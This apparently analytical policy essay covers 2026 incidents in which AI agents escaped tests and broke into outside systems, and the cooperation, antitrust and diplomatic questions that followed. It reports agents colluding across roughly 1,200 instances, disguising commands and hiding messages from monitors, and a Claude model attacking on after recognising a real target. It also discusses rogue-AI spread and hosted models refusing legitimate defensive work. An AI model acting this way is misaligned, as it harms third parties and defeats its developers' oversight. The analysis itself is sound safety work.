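The two companies identified the attacker partly by luck. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. On 21 July, OpenAI announced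 that it was responsible.

Once the companies compared evidence, they established within a day who was responsible. Hugging Face could easily believe OpenAI, since a company has little reason to confess falsely to a break-in. It also accepted that nobody had ordered the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent". The US government would find it much harder to accept China's assurance that nobody had ordered an attack. A Chinese developer that found American passwords in its agents' files would also have to admit to holding them before the two sides could compare evidence.

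OpenAI's competitors seem to have learned of the attack when the public did. Anthropic dates its response from the public announcement. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, which suggests they were not getting them privately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. OpenAI promised a full report without giving a date and published it 36 days after the announcement, although it released some findings in between.

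### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done something similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company found signs of a problem on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

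Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and tried to contact the three victims the same day. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and urged other developers to search their records too.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer could first have noticed | By 26 May | April |
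| When it realised what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| When it began telling victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Who first noticed the break-in | Hugging Face | Anthropic |

In both cases the developer took far longer to notice the problem than to disclose it. Anthropic missed its earliest incidents for about three months, then found them within two days of starting to look. It explained that it and Irregular could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly and monitored them as the tests ran.

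This is the clearest case of one rival helping another in 2026. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, and two organisations learned of break-ins they might otherwise never have discovered. OpenAI only had to say publicly that its agents had escaped a test and attacked someone, and could keep its weights and detection methods secret.

Competition still influenced how Anthropic described its incidents. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways its own case was less serious. For example, Claude had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, and Anthropic had found the incidents before the victims did. Anthropic was right about those differences, but one of the three models, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was probably real. Another, Mythos 5, considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise,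 and only the newest model stopped by itself.

### One testing partner, several rivals

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On 4 August OpenAI reported a separate incident in one of Irregular's tests, according to ComplexDiscovery. Meta's case was public by 7 August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. A Google case also involved Irregular.

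A supplier that works for several rivals can protect them all at once. Irregular, which tests models for competing developers, reportedly cut off internet access for every model it tested, so its customers did not have to negotiate a common rule. It could also have warned OpenAI and Meta as soon as Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, without naming Anthropic, much as an industry centre passes on a bank's report anonymously.

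The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular published its findings without giving dates or a total number of incidents, and without saying whether it had notified the affected organisations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outside readers could not check any of the findings. A testing company such as Irregular depends on its customers' trust and may worry that a frank account would reveal one customer's problems to the others. It may also want to avoid blame for its own mistakes.

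### What governments learned

Governments were slow to learn of some incidents. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 10 to 15 weeks later. The dates alone do not show whether the developer noticed the access late or waited to report it.

When The Record examined the cases involving Irregular, neither the company nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A developer thinking about giving an early warning would have to consider that the recipient might already have asked the police to find the culprit.

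The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also reported that models in its tests had tried to do things outside their assigned tasks. It said the attempts had failed and caused no harm, and that no model had escaped its test environment. It still named the models, gave the number of incidents and when it detected them, notified the people and platforms affected, and promised an independent review. It published more about these failed attempts than Irregular did about successful break-ins. A public body with no product to sell has less to lose from such disclosure, although it still has a reputation to protect.

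None of these cases required a government to trust an adversary. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents only in September, after the July attack was over.

### Who helped

OpenAI says it had help responding from the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, JFrog, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Its account of the response does not name a rival developer, and neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Anthropic's report mentions a rival's staff helping to contain an incident. These accounts contain no evidence that one company asked another's AI system to join the defence, or that any system offered.

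A rival developer's model did help to analyse the attack, without that developer's involvement. Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped to decode most of the commands that the agents had disguised.

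So a Chinese company's AI helped investigate an attack by an American company's AI, and nobody in China had to agree to it. Hugging Face did not have to trust Zhipu with its secrets, since none of the data left Hugging Face's machines. A developer that publishes its weights has in effect agreed in advance to help everyone, including its rivals. The drawback is that attackers get a capable model too. A defender also gets only the model this way, and would still have to ask Zhipu for staff, records or computing power.

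By refusing, the hosted models followed their developers' rules at the expense of a shared defence. The developers probably wanted Hugging Face to succeed, but they had not set up their models to recognise a legitimate defender during an emergency. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models (OpenAI, 2026). However, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time the two companies connected it to OpenAI.

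### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits, the first beginning on 29 July. The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

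They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 had joined the conversation within a few hours of the first message. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on.

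This is striking evidence that AI systems can organise themselves quickly against their principal's wishes. It is weaker evidence that systems from rival companies would do so. All these agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking the same kind of test, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Drexler argued that differences in knowledge and role make collusion harder, and these agents had few such differences. Defenders with a common task might organise just as fast, but only if their companies had already connected them.

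METR took no payment for the investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, when drafting, they took account of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

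Their work focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of how OpenAI missed the signs in May therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word. It is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, but a rival wanting to know how promptly OpenAI reacts to danger would still have to rely on what OpenAI reports.

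METR has since urged independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes, for instance in training. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Even a narrower investigation would probably come too late to help contain a rogue AI that spreads within hours. It would be more useful for preventing the next escape and persuading rivals that the first one was an accident.

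### The open letter of 27 August

The day after OpenAI and METR published their reports, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter on defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that such attacks will become much more common and sophisticated within months.

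It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses. It asks security companies to share threat intelligence and help essential services use AI for defence. It also asks governments to fund services that cannot afford protection, strengthen existing channels for sharing information, and coordinate their responses to incidents around the world. The leading AI developers are asked to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help, and to make it possible to trace AI agents to whoever is responsible for them.

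Much of this makes sense for a weakest-link problem. A hospital or water company with outdated software can give an attacker a way in, and richer organisations would gain by paying to fix it. But the letter does not say who will pay or how much. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* notes that it gives no specific sums, and TechInformed notes that it has no deadlines or binding commitments. A company can sign at almost no cost and wait for the others to contribute, so the number of signatures is little evidence of whether companies will free-ride.

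The letter also does not ask developers to warn each other when their agents escape. It tells them to share threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers, but does not mention rival laboratories. The letter is mainly about outsiders who use AI to attack, although the most prominent attack, more than six weeks earlier, had come from one of the signatories.

### How hopeful the record is

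The speed of disclosure is the first reason for hope. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the two investigations, and told the public the next day. Anthropic reported break-ins that its victims had not noticed. The two competitors admitted serious failures within ten days of each other, and OpenAI's admission helped Anthropic find its problem. Chinese officials had much more trouble admitting what they knew about COVID-19 in January 2020. Hugging Face also worked closely with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it.

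A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had little choice. Suppose disclosure costs a developer $D$, exposure by somebody else costs it $E$, and the chance of exposure is $q$. A developer that cares only about its own losses should disclose if

$$q > \frac{D}{E}$$

With invented values of 10 for $D$ and 40 for $E$, it should disclose once the chance of exposure, $q$, is above 25%. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so $q$ was probably close to 1. OpenAI's prompt disclosure on 21 July is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a secret it expected to keep.

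Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because its victims hadn't noticed anything. But $q$ was rising for Anthropic too, because journalists and customers were asking every developer about similar incidents, and Irregular's involvement meant that another company would know. Disclosure was also less damaging for Anthropic than it had been for OpenAI, because OpenAI had already admitted to an incident. The same pressures may explain why further cases emerged in early August. If so, the first admission helps by making later ones more likely, but a developer still has to be willing to make it.

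The sceptic also argues that the rivals pooled nothing during the attack. They gave each other information afterwards and signed a statement. Hugging Face defended itself with its own staff and a free model, and OpenAI cleaned up its own systems with help from contractors and suppliers. This fits the view that competitors share what they can easily give. It does not prove that they would have refused to share more, because nobody seems to have needed more help.

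The main weakness of these escapes as a test of cooperation against a rogue AI is that the agents ran on computers their developers controlled. OpenAI could therefore shut down the models once it understood what was happening. Nobody had to hunt for copies in a foreign country or persuade a rival to close its data centres, and the agents offered no one a separate deal. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems after a few days, although OpenAI was still removing agents' access to its internal systems on 20 July.

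Because the threat came from the developers' own agents, they had records of what the agents had done and why. This gave them an unusually good view of the threat, but they also had a reason to play it down. The incumbents' argument assumes that the defenders are different systems from the rogue, watching for someone else's mistake. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught another company's agents, but the developers' own monitoring missed or misread what their agents were doing for weeks.

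Those weeks matter more to the prospects of a joint defence than the day or two OpenAI took to tell the public. A direct line to every rival laboratory would have been little use on 27 June, because the people at OpenAI who had seen the warning signs decided to let the test continue.

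## Antitrust and other legal barriers to joint defence

A developer that recognises an escape early may still consult its lawyers before contacting a competitor. Agreements between competitors attract scrutiny under American antitrust law, and the federal government, state governments and customers can all sue over them. Some people who work on AI safety say this risk discourages laboratories from cooperating. Several current and former antitrust officials reply that the law already allows legitimate safety work. If they are right, antitrust law is not a valid reason for a company to withhold a warning.

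The answer depends on what the companies want to do together.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide which restraints are unreasonable in two main ways.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

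Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by the lawyer Felstead (2026), concludes that AI developers could lose an antitrust case even under the rule of reason. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

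Developers can justify many defensive measures without arguing that competition itself endangers public safety, a defence the US Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). If two developers exchange warnings and repair their products faster as a result, their customers get better products, which is the kind of benefit that competition is supposed to produce.

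Section 1 also applies only if there is an agreement, so a developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, and a rival may independently do the same. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to tell the others what it has found and let each decide what to do. That is enough when one company can do the job alone, but it is much less useful for a weakest-link task, where every company must act and each wants to know that the others will before it bears the cost.

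### Four acts in rising order of risk

If two rival developers discover that a rogue AI is attacking them both, they can share attack signatures, such as the addresses of the servers it uses, with less antitrust risk than any other joint response. A list of addresses reveals nothing about either company's prices or plans. In 2000 the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it would not challenge a similar exchange among power companies.

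Sharing information about weaknesses in their models is somewhat riskier. A might warn B that a common training method produces agents that hide their messages from monitors, but to explain the problem, A may have to describe what an unreleased model can do or when A plans to sell it. An analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, treats capabilities, release timing and training investment as more competitively sensitive than reports of particular flaws. Two companies that knew each other's release dates could both slow down without losing ground to the other. They can reduce the risk by leaving such details out of their reports, or by sending the reports through a neutral body that removes them.

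A, B and the main cloud companies might then agree to stop serving company C because they think the rogue controls its accounts. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and courts have condemned some boycotts per se, particularly when powerful firms deprived a competitor of something it needed. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner and that gas companies would not supply gas for it. The association said it tested burners for safety. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the manufacturer also alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors.

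The risk is therefore greatest if C is a small AI developer that competes with A and B. It would be safer for A to publish its evidence and for each cloud company to check that evidence against its own contract with C. But the rogue could then move its work to whichever company decided last.

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause is the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns, because a court could treat it as a simple limit on output. An agreement to delay new models until everybody understands how the rogue escaped would be such a pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger.

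Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, but they risk per se condemnation if they all sign a contract to stop. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

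Enforcers have reason to distrust joint delays that companies present as serving the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that since 1953 they had used a joint anti-smog programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting fault.

### How the risk of a lawsuit changes the choice

Companies might avoid a joint response even if they expected to win in court. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally receives three times the damage it suffered. Each member of a conspiracy is also liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others pay their share.

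Suppose developer A has 5 million subscribers and developer B has 45 million, all paying $20 a month. A court finds that a two-month joint delay cost every subscriber 10% of what they paid. The damage is $4 each, or $200 million in total, which is tripled to $600 million. A could owe all of it, although its own subscribers lost only $20 million. Small developers therefore have an especially strong reason to stay out of joint delays.

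Companies face this legal cost only when they act by agreement. In the earlier worked example without rivalry, helping cost each defender 3, and both helped. Suppose an agreement adds an expected legal cost of 4 for each. Joining a rival that is already helping would then cost 7 but save only 6. Acting alone would still cost 3 and save 8. One defender would therefore fight the rogue while the other stayed out, and the chance of containing it would fall from 90% to 60%.

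### The protection that already exists

American law offers companies several kinds of protection, but most of it covers exchanging information.

| | Attack signatures | Model weaknesses | Joint cut-off | Joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 2015 information-sharing Act | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Business review letter | On request | On request | On request, but doubtful | On request, but doubtful |
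| Cooperative research Act | Within a joint project | Within a joint project | No | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This reassures companies that the agencies themselves are unlikely to sue, but customers and state attorneys general still can. A court may find the agencies' statement persuasive in such a case.

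The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection, because it binds the courts. Its antitrust clause lets companies exchange threat indicators and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, so A could lend B its engineers as well as send it a list of addresses. But the Act expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanging information about future competitive planning, so the joint cut-off and the joint delay could still be challenged under antitrust law. The Act also expires in December unless Congress renews it.

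Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, but the answer often takes months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer public health requests within seven days, and in July 2020 the department cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. Even seven days could be far too long once a rogue AI is spreading, so developers would need to ask before such an emergency.

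The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. A and B could use the Act to build a shared tool for recognising rogue agents. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' separate research, so it would not cover a promise to stop training new models. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says the Act only partially protects agreements to slow AI development.

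The broadest protection comes from the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to protect national defence. A company that follows such an agreement has a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and the agreement took about three months to go from the first public meeting to the final text. An agreement on rogue AI could in principle cover all four acts, but only if officials prepared it in advance and companies chose to join.

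In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had given companies a general guide to this area of law. Under those guidelines, the agencies did not usually challenge a group with a combined market share of 20% or less. The leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded that share, so the guidelines were useful to them more as an explanation of the agencies' reasoning than as a safe harbour. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

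The agencies have since held a public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories. The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by mid-November 2026. That month, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI safety, but many of them wanted guidance or business review letters issued promptly.

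### The dispute over a waiver

Scholars had raised the problem before any AI company asked for a waiver. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny could deter laboratories from joint testing and information sharing even when these were clearly beneficial. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) proposed a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

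The issue became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. As a first step, he proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Next, he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

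Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult. He wrote that the government would not have to take part in the discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI took a different view of what the law required. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The disagreement was smaller than it seemed, because discussing safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit how fast everyone may develop AI.

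Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, said that existing laws deal with dangerous products and that AI is not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought existing law was sufficient, and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern.

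Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected, writing that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. His company would probably have to follow standards that its larger rivals had agreed on. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

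Officials appointed by both parties agree that companies can lawfully share threat information. Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for a developer that discovers a rogue AI and fails to warn its rivals. It played no part in OpenAI's missed alerts before the July attack, since OpenAI needed no agreement with a competitor to stop its own test or warn Hugging Face.

But the officials' reassurance doesn't settle whether companies may delay their models together, and an official's remarks at a conference do not bind a court. The agencies also could not provide all the certainty that Amodei wanted. According to the Mondaq analysis, an agency can explain how it will enforce the law but cannot create a new exemption from it. Customers could therefore still sue despite an agency waiver, and only Congress could remove that risk generally.

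In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Felstead had argued in June that such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, but he thought it the least likely solution in the near term. A law could address the antitrust problem with a joint cut-off in the same way, by requiring every cloud company to close accounts that a designated authority had linked to a rogue AI.

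### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI) in federal court in Northern California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

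Much of the plaintiffs' case rests on public statements. They say that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, confirmed the agreement when they responded to Amodei on 12 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

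The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything definite. Altman endorsed the idea of pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. These replies share no schedule or limit. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, so the plaintiffs will probably want to know what the companies discussed during the weeks of joint work that Lehane described.

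SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. The judge refused to separate it, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

Four non-profit groups are suing the same companies and Meta for the opposite reason. On 12 November they asked a California state court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they win, the court could impose the kind of joint delay that the subscribers say the companies cannot legally arrange themselves.

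### European competition law

European Union law is more open to this kind of agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts those that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
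- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The companies accounted for more than 90% of European sales. The Commission counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills, and noted that the companies would still compete on price and quality.

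Developers could make a similar case for withholding only models that share the flaw behind an escape, and only until they had fixed it. They would still compete with one another through the models already on sale. A general slowdown with no end date would be harder to defend as indispensable.

The Commission does not accept every agreement about cleaner or safer technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Companies must also judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions, and must prove that it does if somebody challenges it.

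### Entering other people's computers

An antitrust exemption would not let one firm delete a rogue AI from another's servers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter or damage most computers without authorisation, and it has no general exception for private companies acting in self-defence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and laws in other countries impose similar limits. Even if a developer owns the weights of its escaped model, that doesn't entitle it to break into a hospital's computer to erase them.

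The 2015 Act allows companies to defend their own systems, and other people's systems with written consent. It does not authorise measures that destroy or gain unauthorised access to anybody else's computers. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017, and again in 2019, would have let victims pursue attackers outside their own networks under certain conditions, but it never passed. One objection was that victims could easily misidentify the attacker and damage an innocent owner's machine, a mistake similar to the Indian navy's when it sank a captured fishing boat.

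Governments can act where companies cannot, usually with a judge's permission. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI delete backdoors from hundreds of hacked email servers without first asking the owners. The court gave permission 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used. Officials could prepare much faster procedures for a rogue AI, but an American warrant would not authorise anyone to delete copies of it in China.

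This law is a more serious obstacle to removing a rogue AI than antitrust law is to detecting one. B can solve the problem by giving A access, but millions of small owners may not notice a request for access or know whether to trust it. Unlike the rogue, an aligned AI system that respects the law would have to wait for their permission.

### Helping defenders abroad

Export controls limit what a developer may send to foreign defenders. American rules generally do not restrict published information, so a company can post a software patch online for anyone to use, including people in China. It may need a licence to send advanced chips, unpublished technology or certain hacking tools abroad. In 2017 the countries that coordinate these controls exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to cyber incidents. Sending a Chinese government agency software that can break into computers still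 generally requires an American licence, even if the agency wants to use it against a rogue AI.

The US government can also step in at short notice. In June it made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its strongest models, citing national security (Cravath, 2026). Anthropic had just promised to make Mythos more widely available for cyber defence. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might cut them off.

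These restrictions exist because an AI system that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and a Chinese agency might keep the system after the emergency. Amodei's November essay favours working with China on AI safety while keeping export controls. These aims are compatible as long as the governments exchange only warnings and evidence, but they conflict if China cannot remove the rogue from its own data centres without American chips or models, because the controls that protect America's lead would also leave the rogue in place.

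## Standing arrangements for a joint response

Governments could approve such exports, and much else that a joint defence would need, before a rogue AI appears. Supporters of preparation argue that agreed procedures would let officials act within hours instead of wasting those hours arguing about procedure. Sceptics expect rivals to sign a vague agreement, ignore it in a crisis, or use it against each other.

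### One warning, hour by hour

An arrangement has to specify what counts as an incident, who responds, how the recipient can tell that a message is genuine, what officials may do without further approval, and who pays.

Suppose an American developer finds copies of its model on 200 machines it does not control, some of which belong to a Chinese cloud company. The number of machines doubles every four hours. The American and Chinese governments have a communication channel but have made no other arrangements for a joint response.

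The developer's managers spend six hours arguing about whether they have found a theft, a fault or something they must report. The definition of a reportable incident could be as simple as any copy of an advanced model running in another country without its developer's permission. That would also cover ordinary thefts, so the channel would carry some unnecessary warnings, but nobody would have to prove that an AI had gone rogue before reporting it.

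Officials in Washington then take four hours to decide which department should send the message. It reaches Beijing at four in the morning, and the official who handles AI reads it at eight. Duty officers working around the clock would remove most of this delay.

Chinese officials next have to check that the warning is real, because a rogue AI that could break into government networks could also send false messages, for instance to trick them into switching off the machines searching for it. They ask their embassy to confirm the warning in person, which takes six hours. If the governments had already exchanged codes on paper, which an AI can't steal by hacking, the check would take minutes.

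The official who accepts the warning has no power to close accounts. Ministers need 12 hours to agree on an order, partly because the cloud company wants to know who will compensate it if the warning is wrong. If a duty officer were authorized in advance, they could freeze the listed accounts for 72 hours without deleting anything, and a joint fund could pay for losses from mistaken freezes.

The table compares this case with one in which the governments had settled everything beforehand. All the times are invented.

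| Step | Hour finished, nothing settled | Machines by then | Hour finished, all settled | Machines by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the escape | 6 | About 570 | 1 | About 240 |
| The right official in Beijing reads the warning | 14 | About 2,300 | 2 | About 280 |
| Beijing confirms that it is genuine | 20 | 6,400 | 3 | About 340 |
| The cloud company freezes the accounts | 32 | 51,200 | 4 | 400 |

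Even the fast response would fail if only the Chinese company froze its accounts, because the remaining copies would notice and move. The governments would have to agree to freeze accounts in every country at the same time, which might mean waiting for the slowest country.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 that a channel for such warnings should exist. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical texts in which both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "SI", for super intelligence, the official American name for AI since that month, where China's State Council used "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while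 the State Council said it would take place in November.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would tell the other. *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Infostart, reported that earlier talks had concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security. A threshold that high would exclude the first hours of an escape, when 200 infected machines still seem to be a problem for only one company.

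The texts also do not name anyone to answer the channel. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a statement by China's commerce ministry that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would establish the dialogue as part of their trade consultations and had already held a first session. The two men meet often, so they can settle details quickly, but a trade dispute could interrupt their work on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If AI agents attacked a power grid, US Treasury officials and generals might each assume that the other group was calling Beijing.

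Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After the September summit he had gone further and said future talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such protocols would go beyond the channel's warnings and begin to organise a joint response.

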